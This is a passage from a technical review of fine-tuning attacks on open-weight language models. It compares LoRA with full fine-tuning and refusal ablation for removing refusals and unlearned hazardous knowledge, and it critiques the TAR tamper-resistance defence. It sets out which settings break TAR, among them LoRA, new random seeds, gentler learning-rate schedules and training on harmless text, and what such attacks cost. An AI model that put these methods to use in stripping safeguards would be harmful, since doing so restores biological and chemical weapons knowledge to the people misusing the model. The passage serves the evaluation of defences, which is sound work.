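Refusal ablation beat LoRA on every model where the team used both, and it hardly affected the quality of the answers. The LoRA models, especially the smaller ones, wrote noticeably worse answers, although their WMDP scores had barely moved. Since a rank-one change can remove refusals with little loss of quality, LoRA's limited rank is unlikely to explain its worse results. A more plausible cause is the training itself, which pushes the model to imitate everything about a few dozen examples, including their style and length. Full-parameter training on the same examples could have the same side effect, but the team did not test it.

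A single direction doesn't explain refusal in every model. Ablating one direction only partly removed refusal from the 1B model, and it failed on the smallest Qwen model, which already complied with 74% of the biological requests as released. The team could not produce a good ablated version of the 405B model, but LoRA worked on it. Fine-tuning doesn't require the attacker to find the right direction first, so it can still succeed where refusal depends on several directions or a more complex mechanism.

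## How closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning on ordinary tasks

Most comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning train a model on ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, programming or customer support, and measure how much it learns with each method. An attacker's training run works the same way, so these results help predict when LoRA would work less well for an attacker than full fine-tuning.

*LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, compares full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. The team trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one of general instructions and one of worked reasoning, and searched for the best learning rate (the step size) separately in each case. They compared the methods by loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token.

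At high ranks, the loss fell at the same pace under LoRA as under full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Schulman's team concluded that an adapter learns as well as the full model until the training data exceed what it can store, after which it learns less efficiently. The number of examples at which this happens therefore depends on the size of the adapter. For small and medium-sized instruction datasets, the team found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning.

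### Whether earlier results disagree

The title of an earlier study, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, seems to contradict this. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics. In one set of runs, they continued its pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. In the other, they used question-answer pairs, totalling 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics. The table gives the percentage of test problems the trained models solved. The rank-64 scores were measured after four passes through the data, and the rest are peak scores.

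| Training data | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Python code | – | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Raw mathematical web pages | – | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Programming questions and answers | 41.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 62.4 | 63.4 | 64.2 |

LoRA was clearly worse than full fine-tuning when training on raw text. Full fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens of code did about as well as rank-256 LoRA on 20 billion. When training on question-answer pairs, rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in programming and nearly matched it in mathematics, but the commonly used rank 16 scored only 35.8% in programming.

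The two studies mostly agree. Both found that LoRA falls behind on very large datasets, and that a high enough rank closes most or all of the gap on instruction data. The title of Biderman and colleagues' paper, "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less," describes the harder cases; when they trained on a broad mixture of instructions and conversations, even low ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality.

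The attacks on refusals used far less data than any of these runs, in most cases 5,000 examples or fewer. In the closest comparison in scale, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) of Baseten trained nine models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA at rank 64 achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Thinking Machines' claim of equal performance is therefore slightly too strong, though few attackers would notice the difference.

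The gap also narrowed as the models grew, from an average of 0.008 nats (a unit of loss) at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.003 at 32 billion. An attacker therefore seems to lose least by using LoRA on large models, where limited hardware makes it most necessary. Rank also made little difference. Rank 8 was at most 0.010 nats worse than rank 64, and rank 128 improved on rank 64 by less than 0.001 nats.

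But a small difference in loss doesn't guarantee equally useful answers. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 2,700 conversations about insurance claims and used another model to rate its answers. The fully fine-tuned model scored 4.47 for completing the task, while LoRA at rank 128 scored 2.10. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 had barely helped, so a shortage of capacity is an unlikely cause. A poorly chosen learning rate could produce such a gap, or adapters may be bad at learning procedures with many dependent steps. If adapters do have this weakness, LoRA could work less well than full fine-tuning, even with little data, for an attacker who wants a model that follows a long procedure and not just one that stops refusing.

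### Settings that make LoRA look weaker than it is

A LoRA attack can fail because its settings are poor, so a tester who tries only one configuration may mistake the failure for evidence that the defence works.

One such setting is which matrices to adapt. Many papers followed Hu and colleagues in adapting only the attention matrices, but Thinking Machines found this clearly inferior. On Llama 3.1 8B, attention-only LoRA at rank 256 did worse than LoRA on only the feed-forward matrices at rank 128, although both trained about a quarter of a billion parameters. Adapting the attention matrices as well as the feed-forward ones brought no further benefit.

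The learning rate matters even more. In Thinking Machines' sweep of 14 models, the best rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and preliminary evidence suggested a ratio closer to 15 for runs of under about 100 steps. O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33, perhaps partly because their runs lasted only about 80 to 625 steps.

Nobody has fully explained the ratio of LoRA's best learning rate to full fine-tuning's, and it probably isn't constant. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives how the best rate should change with the model's width. LoRA's best rate should shrink with width just as full fine-tuning's does under one way of initialising and scaling the adapter, but more slowly under another, in which case the ratio would be larger for wider models.

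A wrong learning rate can also reduce LoRA's accuracy more than full fine-tuning's. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares the two methods at classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. The learning rates chosen in advance were four times too high for both methods, which lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points for LoRA and 0.2 for full fine-tuning. Reusing a full fine-tuning rate for LoRA would make the rate too low by an even larger factor, and the model would hardly change in a short run.

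*Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that ten published variants of LoRA reached similar peak scores once each had a suitable learning rate, although one needed a rate more than 10 times lower than ordinary LoRA did. A defence that stops several variants at one shared rate may therefore have faced only one or two well-tuned attacks.

Batch size, the number of examples used for each update, has a smaller effect. Thinking Machines found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning on a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, regardless of rank. Both methods did best with small batches, so an attacker loses little by keeping batches small.

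### Reinforcement learning and computing cost

All the results so far come from supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B, even at rank 1.

The team had expected this, because a reward carries very little information. Their example used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which gives about 320,000 bits if each attempt yields one bit (right or wrong). A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to hold that much information.

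In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by training only 13 parameters. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Qwen2.5's pretraining already included data chosen to improve its mathematics, so the training probably brought out an existing ability more than it created a new one.

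An experiment by Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, supports that reading. They hid random codes in a small model's training data and trained the same kind of adapter with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning. Supervised learning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never guessed a code and so was almost never rewarded. A tiny adapter trained by reinforcement learning could therefore be enough to change how a model uses what it knows, but it would be a poor way to teach facts that the model never produces.

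LoRA saves less computation per step as its rank rises. For a square matrix with N rows, Thinking Machines count 3N² multiplications and additions per token for full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6NR for LoRA at rank R. When N is 4,096, LoRA needs 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256, and the saving disappears at about rank 680.

LoRA uses less computation per step, but it can use more overall if it needs many more steps. In Biderman and colleagues' mathematics runs, full fine-tuning reached 64.1% after two passes through the data, while rank-256 LoRA took eight passes to reach its peak of 63.4%. By the formula above, LoRA used about three times as much computation for a slightly worse result. For the short runs that remove refusals, the difference in cost is very small whichever method uses less computation.

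### How much an adapter can hold

An adapter's capacity can be compared roughly with the amount of information in a dataset. Thinking Machines use an earlier estimate that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. Tan and colleagues measured LoRA's capacity by training adapters to memorise random tokens, which a model can predict only by storing them. On a very small model, a rank-16 adapter stored 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5.

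Thinking Machines' rule of thumb is that training data contains about 1 bit of information per token. A trained model can already predict most of what comes next in a text, so it has to store only the rest.

The rank-16 adapter for Llama 3 8B has 42 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold 84 million bits, or about 10 megabytes.

| Training data | Tokens | Bits to memorise all of it | Compared with the adapter's capacity |
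|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 question-answer pairs of 300 tokens each | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 2% |
| Biderman and colleagues' programming questions and answers | 73 million | 73 million | 87% |
| A large body of new technical text | 300 million | 300 million | 3.6 times |
| Biderman and colleagues' raw Python code | 20 billion | 20 billion | 240 times |

This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It overstates what an attacker needs, because a model can learn the facts in a text without memorising its wording. It may also overstate what an adapter will hold in practice, because Tan and colleagues trained for up to 256,000 steps to approach the limit. After 16,000 steps, their adapters held 14 to 34% less.

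Actual results fit the estimate only loosely. A rank-16 adapter for Llama 2 7B has about 40 million parameters. By the estimate, Biderman and colleagues' programming data would nearly fill it, and the adapter did lag well behind full fine-tuning. But a rank-64 adapter, which has four times as many parameters, also lagged.

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* that adapters can struggle far below their theoretical capacity. They taught 8-billion-parameter models up to 20,000 tokens of invented phone numbers or altered facts. Accuracy fell as the amount of material grew, and the lowest-rank adapters declined first. Even if every token were random, 20,000 tokens would carry about 340,000 bits, while a rank-2 adapter on all seven matrices in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B should hold about 10 million. Evidently, training can fail to store the data even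 when the adapter has room for it.

Experiments on teaching new knowledge give mixed results. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on synthetic texts about Brazil's official clinical guidelines. The original model correctly answered 27.9% of open questions about the guidelines. With about 18 million tokens of training text, LoRA raised this to 65.2% and full fine-tuning to 66.3%. With about 70 million tokens, LoRA reached 77.1% and full fine-tuning 86.3%.

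LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning as the data grew, as Thinking Machines' account predicts. But the larger dataset mostly reworded the same 178 guidelines and added few facts, so full fine-tuning may instead have gained more than LoRA from seeing each fact expressed in different ways. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), by contrast, LoRA matched or slightly beat full training at teaching a 1-billion-parameter model about recent events when the rank was high enough.

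These results suggest that LoRA and full fine-tuning should be nearly equal at removing refusals, which takes only a small change and little data. Full fine-tuning may do better when an attacker has to teach a model knowledge it lacks, for example because its developers filtered the pretraining data. Any advantage should grow with the amount of material and shrink as the attacker raises LoRA's rank. At rank 64, LoRA's estimated capacity on Llama 3 8B is already about 340 million bits.

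### Which method damages the model less

Fine-tuning on one subject can weaken a model's other abilities, which researchers call forgetting. Attackers want the model to lose its refusals but keep its other abilities, because a model that answers every request but reasons badly is less useful to them. If LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, it could be a better attack as well as a cheaper one.

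Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA often preserves more of a model's existing abilities than full fine-tuning does. They averaged the models' scores on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4% and the rank-64 LoRA model 50.9%. After training on mathematics questions, the fully fine-tuned model scored 55.9% and the rank-256 LoRA model 56.7%.

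A model that learns less will naturally forget less, so it is fairer to compare models that have learned the new task equally well. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison with RoBERTa, a small language model, on six classification tasks. LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning, though at high learning rates it forgot more.

They traced the damage to a particular change in the weights. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a direction (its singular vectors) and a strength (its singular value). Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing strong patterns. LoRA often added *intruder dimensions*, the team's name for strong new patterns that resembled none of the originals. RoBERTa models with more intruder dimensions forgot more.

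To test whether the intruders caused the forgetting, the team weakened them after training. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics, cutting the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Two models can therefore do equally well on the new task but differ in how much they have forgotten, which is why the paper's title calls their equivalence an illusion. This doesn't contradict the Thinking Machines results, because Thinking Machines measured how well LoRA learns and didn't measure forgetting.

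Work from 2026 suggests that LoRA's advantage in forgetting less comes at least partly from how learning rates were chosen, rather than from the method itself. Biderman and colleagues had kept only the learning rate that gave the best learning, but Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared many. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, usually by lowering the rate. When they kept only the rate that gave the best learning for each method, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' result. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also reports that, among models trained to the same loss, those trained at lower rates keep more of their original abilities.

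In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), simply lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting but left the model noticeably worse at the new task.

When the aim is to add knowledge, LoRA may lose its advantage of causing less forgetting. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports that both methods caused about the same amount of forgetting after learning the same number of new answers. In the Brazilian study, LoRA did worse. The original model averaged 68.8% on five tests outside the guidelines. After the smaller training run, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 66.9% and the LoRA model 62.8%.

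An attacker can't count on LoRA to preserve a model's other abilities. It didn't do so in the smaller Llama models that Dombrowski and colleagues attacked. The learning rate and the amount of training probably affect the damage more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning does. LoRA does reduce the computing resources needed to try several settings and keep the least damaged model.

The risk could be greater for an attacker who trains in stages, for instance by teaching missing knowledge before removing refusals. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Intruder dimensions built up, and the model lost earlier skills faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning at every rank. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the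 opposite for BERT, a similar model. Forgetting was 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning. But LoRA's final accuracy across the tasks was also lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%, so the model may have forgotten less partly because it had learned less.

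## TAR: a defence trained only against full-parameter attacks

Once a model is public, an attacker can try both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so a safeguard that withstands only one of them gives little protection. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) proposed a defence called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). During training, TAR repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack, measures how well it worked, and adjusts the original weights to make such attacks less effective. All the simulated attacks were full-parameter, and in the main experiment LoRA was the most effective attack against the finished safeguard.

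The team built four versions of Llama 3 8B. Three are trained to unlearn the proxy knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons that the WMDP benchmark measures, and the fourth is trained to preserve refusals. The ideal WMDP score for the unlearning versions is 25%, the same as random guessing, both before and after an attack.

### How TAR works

TAR starts with an initial safeguard, which need not resist tampering. For unlearning, the team used a method they call random mapping. They gave each token a fixed random vector, then trained the model so that its activations on hazardous text pointed towards those vectors and no longer carried their usual information. At the same time, they trained the model normally on other text to preserve its remaining abilities.

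The software then repeats the following round 750 times:

1. Starting from the current weights, θ, it simulates an attack with 64 steps of fine-tuning, which produces attacked weights θ′.
2. It measures the *tamper-resistance loss* at θ′, on hazardous text that the simulated attack did not train on. A low loss means the attack went badly.
3. It measures the *retain loss* at θ, on harmless text. A low loss means the model has kept its other abilities.
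4. It discards θ′ and updates θ to reduce both losses.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over the simulated attacks, and the two constants λ set how much each loss counts. In the biology version, the tamper-resistance loss counted four times as much as the retain loss.

The retain loss combines the model's ordinary error in predicting harmless text with the squared distance between its current activations on that text and its activations just after the initial safeguard. The distance term discourages changes to how the model processes harmless text.

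The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a great deal. An attacker fine-tunes to reduce cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. Earlier work by Peter Henderson and colleagues trained a model to maximize the attacker's cross-entropy. But cross-entropy has no upper limit, so this training can become unstable. When Tamirisa's team tried the same approach with the cross-entropy capped, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of each simulated attack, then quickly came back down.

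They switched to entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy (H) is highest when the model gives every token the same probability. For Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is log(128,256), or about 11.76. TAR uses −H as the tamper-resistance loss, so it favours weights that still produce close to uniform predictions after an attack. This kept the attacker's loss high at all 64 steps.

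An exact gradient would be very expensive to compute. Write the attacked weights as θ′ = θ + a(θ), where a(θ) is the total change that the attack makes. Any adjustment to θ also alters a(θ), so an exact calculation would have to trace its effects through all 64 steps. TAR treats a(θ) as a constant instead, which gives

∇_θ L_TR(θ′) ≈ ∇_θ′ L_TR(θ′)

TAR computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights. This first-order approximation comes from meta-learning, where researchers normally use it to find weights that are easy to fine-tune, whereas TAR uses it to find ones that are hard to fine-tune on one subject.

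The team also saved computation by measuring the loss at intervals along each simulated attack, because a 64-step attack passes through the weights that shorter attacks would have reached. Even so, 750 rounds of 64 steps required at least 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, and the team trained on eight 80 GB GPUs. Longer simulated attacks gave longer-lasting resistance, so a developer can gain some robustness by using more computing power.

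### What TAR achieved and what it cost

The table shows results, in percentages, for the biology version, including tests with each half of the method removed in turn. The first column is accuracy on MMLU, excluding subjects related to biological weapons, and the last is the average over 26 fine-tuning attacks. RMU is an earlier unlearning method.

| Model | Other subjects | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attack |
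|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama 3 8B | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Random mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| TAR (both stages) | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

TAR held average accuracy after an attack to about ten points above random guessing, while RMU lost nearly all its effect. But TAR also lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on subjects unrelated to biological weapons. A smaller weight on the tamper-resistance loss kept accuracy on those subjects higher, at 62.5%, but let accuracy after an attack rise to 39.9%.

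In the row for simulated attacks alone, fine-tuning attacks unexpectedly lowered the model's biology score from 47.3% to 35.5%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when an attack fails to restore the hazardous knowledge, the model's accuracy on other subjects is also low afterwards. So TAR often causes the attack to ruin the model, rather than leaving the attacker with a working model that lacks one subject.

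TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3. Before any fine-tuning attack, TAR raised the jailbreak success rate from 14.7% to 31.4%. It also lowered a chat-quality score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### LoRA in the original tests

The team varied the data, learning rates, optimizers and schedules of their attacks, but seldom the update class.

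| Version | Simulated attacks in training | Full-parameter test attacks | LoRA test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 6, all full-parameter | 24 | 2 |
| Chemical | 6, all full-parameter | 22 | 2 |
| Cyber | 6, all full-parameter | 22 | 2 |
| Refusal | 3, all full-parameter | 5 | 0 |

The LoRA tests used rank 16 on all seven matrices in each block, which gives the 42-million-parameter adapter counted earlier for this model. The results below are for the biology version. Each is an average over three random seeds, which determine random choices such as the order of the training examples.

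| Attack on the biology version | Number of attacks | WMDP biology after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter, various settings | 18 | 24–30% |
| Full-parameter, a different optimizer (Adadelta) | 2 | 43% and 44% |
| Full-parameter, learning rate repeatedly lowered and reset | 2 | 53% and 52% |
| Full-parameter, very low learning rate | 2 | 60% and 61% |
| LoRA | 2 | 68% and 62% |

Each LoRA attack has a full-parameter counterpart with the same data, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. Both counterparts left the model at 25%, while LoRA brought it close to the undefended model's 70.5%, reaching 68% at the lower learning rate and 62% at the higher one.

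Weights that restore the model's biology knowledge were therefore within reach of full fine-tuning too, yet eighteen full-parameter attacks ended up nowhere near them.

The other two unlearning versions give a more mixed picture (all figures are percentages):

| Version | Undefended | Average of full-parameter attacks | Strongest full-parameter attack | LoRA, lower rate | LoRA, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
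| Biology | 70.5 | about 33 | 61 | 68 | 62 |
| Chemical | 47.8 | about 26 | 38 | 38 | 32 |
| Cyber | 46.4 | about 28 | 36 | 36 | 34 |

On the chemical and cyber versions, LoRA restored between a fifth and a half of the lost accuracy and did no better than the strongest full-parameter attack. TAR therefore gave some protection against LoRA, but in all three subjects it resisted LoRA less well than it resisted most full-parameter attacks.

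The first version of the TAR paper, which used 28 attacks, already describes TAR as "currently not robust" to parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The later version refers to "varying robustness" and adds that unfamiliar learning rates can also weaken the defence.

### How the average hid the failure

The headline figure of 35.2% gives each of the 26 attacks equal weight, so the two LoRA attacks hardly affect it. Suppose both had restored the model's full 70.5%. The other 24 attacks would then have to average

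(26 × 35.2 − 2 × 70.5) / 24 = 32.3%

If TAR failed completely against LoRA attacks, the headline figure would therefore rise by only about 3 points. The actual LoRA scores of 68% and 62% are close to complete failure.

| Way of summarising the same biology results | WMDP biology after attack |
|---|---|
| All 26 attacks count equally | 35% |
| LoRA and full-parameter attacks each count for half | about 49% |
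| Only the strongest attack counts | 68% |

An attacker needs only one method that works and can test the model after each attempt, so the 68% is the best guide to security. The 35% depends mostly on how many similar full-parameter attacks the testers included. Ten more failed attacks would have lowered it without making the model any safer.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that 20 of the original 28 attacks were variations of one approach on one dataset, and that only two used LoRA. They think a security evaluation should emphasise the worst case.

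### Whether the LoRA attacks were too weak

The two LoRA attacks used the same learning rates as their full-parameter counterparts, although LoRA's best rate is usually about ten times higher. The tests could therefore have understated how effective LoRA attacks can be.

This hardly matters in the biology version, because LoRA succeeded anyway. The same attacks also restored biology accuracy to between 69% and 72% on models with four other unlearning methods, so the rate was high enough to defeat an ordinary safeguard.

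The chemical and cyber results are harder to interpret. LoRA restored almost all the lost accuracy in the models with other safeguards, but only part of it in the TAR models. A better-tuned attack might have restored more. However, doubling the learning rate made LoRA 2 to 6 points less effective on all three TAR versions. These differences are small, but they don't support the idea that a higher rate would have helped.

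A low rate may even have been an advantage. Adam's first step moves every trained number by about the learning rate, η. In full fine-tuning, each weight therefore changes by about η. In LoRA, only B moves at first, and the change in each weight is α/r times a sum of r products, each combining a change of size η in B with a random entry of A. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, the entries of A usually start at a typical size of about 0.009. With the team's settings (r = 16 and α/r = 2), the typical change in a weight is

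2 × √16 × 0.009 × η ≈ 0.07η

So at the same learning rate, LoRA's first step changes each weight by less than a tenth as much as full fine-tuning's does. The two most effective full-parameter attacks on the biology version also took small steps, using a learning rate one tenth of the lowest in TAR's training. Small steps may also be part of why LoRA worked.

Small steps can't be the whole explanation, because full-parameter attacks with low learning rates left accuracy on the chemical and cyber versions between 25% and 30%, below LoRA's results. Testers could separate the two causes by running LoRA and full fine-tuning at a wide range of learning rates and comparing the best result from each.

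### Independent tests

Qi and colleagues tested the biology version of TAR with six attack configurations. They took four from the original paper, three full-parameter and one LoRA, and designed two more, both full-parameter. LoRA largely broke the safeguard, as it had in the original paper, but the full-parameter attacks did much better than that paper had reported.

The team first reran the three original full-parameter attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. Tamirisa's team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. In the new tests, each attack's best run exceeded 60%, compared with about 71% for the undefended model.

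Part of the difference came from a library in the original test code that overrode the chosen seed, so the test attacks read their data in orders already used in TAR's training. After fixing this, Tamirisa's team found that the attacker's loss stayed high for 500 steps under all five seeds they tried, but varied from seed to seed after that. Their revised tests run for 500 steps and report the average of three seeds. This is fairer than relying on one seed, but an average can hide a successful attack, whether it is taken over seeds or over attack methods.

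A safeguard that fails only occasionally offers little protection, because attacks are cheap to repeat. If one run in five succeeds, an attacker has a 67% chance of at least one success in five tries and an 89% chance in ten. By Qi's estimate of the computation, a typical 1,000-step full-parameter attack would take about two hours on an A100 running at 40% of its rated speed, and would cost about $7 at the rental rate derived from Volkov's figures. The LoRA attack needed 80% as much computation.

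Qi's team then plotted the attacker's loss and gradients to see how TAR worked. In the first few steps of a full-parameter attack, the gradients were extremely large and the loss rose sharply. They suspect that these gradients cause huge changes to the weights, which damage the model before it can learn anything. This fits the original team's observation that failed attacks leave the model performing badly on other subjects too.

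They therefore designed a full-parameter attack that raises the learning rate more slowly at the start and lowers it later. The spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the attack consistently restored most of the model's accuracy. Attacks also became more reliable when the team replaced the original training code with a widely used public library.

In their other new configuration, the model was trained only on harmless biology text, which TAR's own training had tried to preserve, but its accuracy on WMDP biology largely recovered. Text without the hazardous material can't teach it to a model, so TAR must have left much of the knowledge in the weights and only made it hard to reach. This also helps explain LoRA's success. The adapter only had to undo whatever was blocking access to facts the model already had, not store a subject's worth of new ones.

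Some of that knowledge was accessible without any fine-tuning. The first model Tamirisa's team released scored 24% on WMDP biology in the standard format. When Qi's team put a start-of-text marker before each question, the model scored 40%. When they used Llama 3's chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers, it scored more than 45%.

Tamirisa's team had meanwhile found that their supposedly harmless training text contained a good deal of the biology they wanted to remove. They cleaned the data and released a second model, which scored between 24% and 28% in all four formats that Qi's team compared. But this model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning, and the results above on seeds, schedules and harmless text all come from it.

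The second model was also worse at harmless biology. Qi's team asked each model 100 basic questions, such as what microbiology is, and measured how unnatural the answers looked to an older language model. The score rose from 3.8 for ordinary Llama 3 to 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second, which often answered with strings of unrelated words. Other tests also showed serious damage (all figures are percentages):

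| Test | Undefended | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

For the unlearning versions, the original paper measured the loss of other abilities mainly with MMLU, where scores fell by about 10 points. The loss is far greater on the mathematics and programming tests, which require the model to write out an answer instead of picking a letter. TAR also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests in general. Few developers would release a model in this state, however well it resisted tampering.

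Qi's team found similar problems in a second defence, RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. With new random seeds, the worst runs at two of the three learning rates made the defended model almost as harmful as the same attacks made undefended Llama 2-Chat. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also brought back much of the harmful behaviour.

*Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), a graduate thesis at MIT, tested TAR against both full-parameter and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. TAR made models more resistant than models without a safeguard, but the same attack could succeed from one random initialisation and fail from another. LoRA adds a further source of randomness because its matrix A starts with random values. Zhang calls the inconsistency a critical security risk,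 since one successful attack is enough to produce a model that people can misuse.

### Which failures were due to LoRA

TAR failed in several different ways, and only one of them involves the update class.

| What the testers changed | Update class | Result on WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA in place of full fine-tuning | LoRA | 68%, against 25% for full fine-tuning |
| Random seed | Full-parameter | Best of five runs above 60% |
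| Learning-rate schedule | Full-parameter | Most of the accuracy restored, consistently |
| Schedule and data (harmless text only) | Full-parameter | Most of the accuracy restored |
| Prompt format | No training | Above 45% for the first model, no gain for the second |

The choice of LoRA clearly made a difference under those settings, and a lucky seed is unlikely to explain the result. Tamirisa's team averaged three seeds for each attack, LoRA was far more effective at both learning rates, and Qi's team reproduced the break.

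But once Qi's team had stabilised full fine-tuning, it also defeated TAR. LoRA's advantage was that it worked with ordinary settings, while full fine-tuning needed a better schedule or several attempts. An attacker who knew nothing about TAR could have accidentally broken the biology version by following a standard LoRA tutorial. An attacker using full fine-tuning would more often have ruined the model, at least at first.

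### Whether adding LoRA to the training would fix TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues suggested in the first version of their paper that future work could easily fix TAR's failure against LoRA, presumably by including LoRA among the simulated attacks. Qi and colleagues reply that if an attacker might use LoRA, its success counts as a security failure, and that the original paper's security claims don't emphasize this failure enough.

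Qi's team compare evaluating defences to rating safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A defence could earn a similarly limited rating if its developers state which tools they tested. TAR's rating would cover some kinds of full-parameter fine-tuning for 500 steps. That rating would have little practical value, because attackers could use LoRA instead, which is cheaper, needs less memory and is at least as easy to obtain.

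The best evidence that TAR is fixable is that a change to its training reduced an earlier weakness. Intermediate versions had failed against attacks that trained on hazardous and harmless text in turn. When the team added simulated versions of these attacks to the training, accuracy after the test attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The simulated attacks lasted 64 steps and began with harmless text, whereas the test attacks lasted 500 steps and began with hazardous text. TAR's resistance therefore extended beyond the exact attacks used in its training.

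The benefit also extended to other attacks. Average accuracy across all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%, which implies that the average for the 24 attacks of other kinds fell from about 43.8% to 35.7%. Such a large side benefit makes it plausible that training against simulated LoRA attacks would help against a range of LoRA settings.

But the added attacks were still full-parameter, and the model with this fix is the same one that reached 68% under LoRA. Resistance to one kind of full-parameter attack extended to others but not to LoRA. Similarly, resistance to one LoRA rank might extend to another but not to prefix tuning, ReFT or future PEFT methods.

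TAR's objective allows a developer to simulate LoRA attacks. The developer could train an adapter for 64 steps, merge it into the weights to get θ′, and then continue as before. The simulated attacks would need less memory than full-parameter ones, although the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss would still cover every weight.

It is less clear what the model would learn from training against LoRA. If TAR works mainly by making the first few steps of full fine-tuning explode, the model would have to learn another way to resist LoRA, whose first steps are much smaller. Training against LoRA might also do more damage to the model's other abilities, which TAR had already damaged badly. A convincing test would be to train against LoRA, then attack with ranks, learning rates and seeds not used in training, and repeat the full-parameter attacks to check that the old protection survived.

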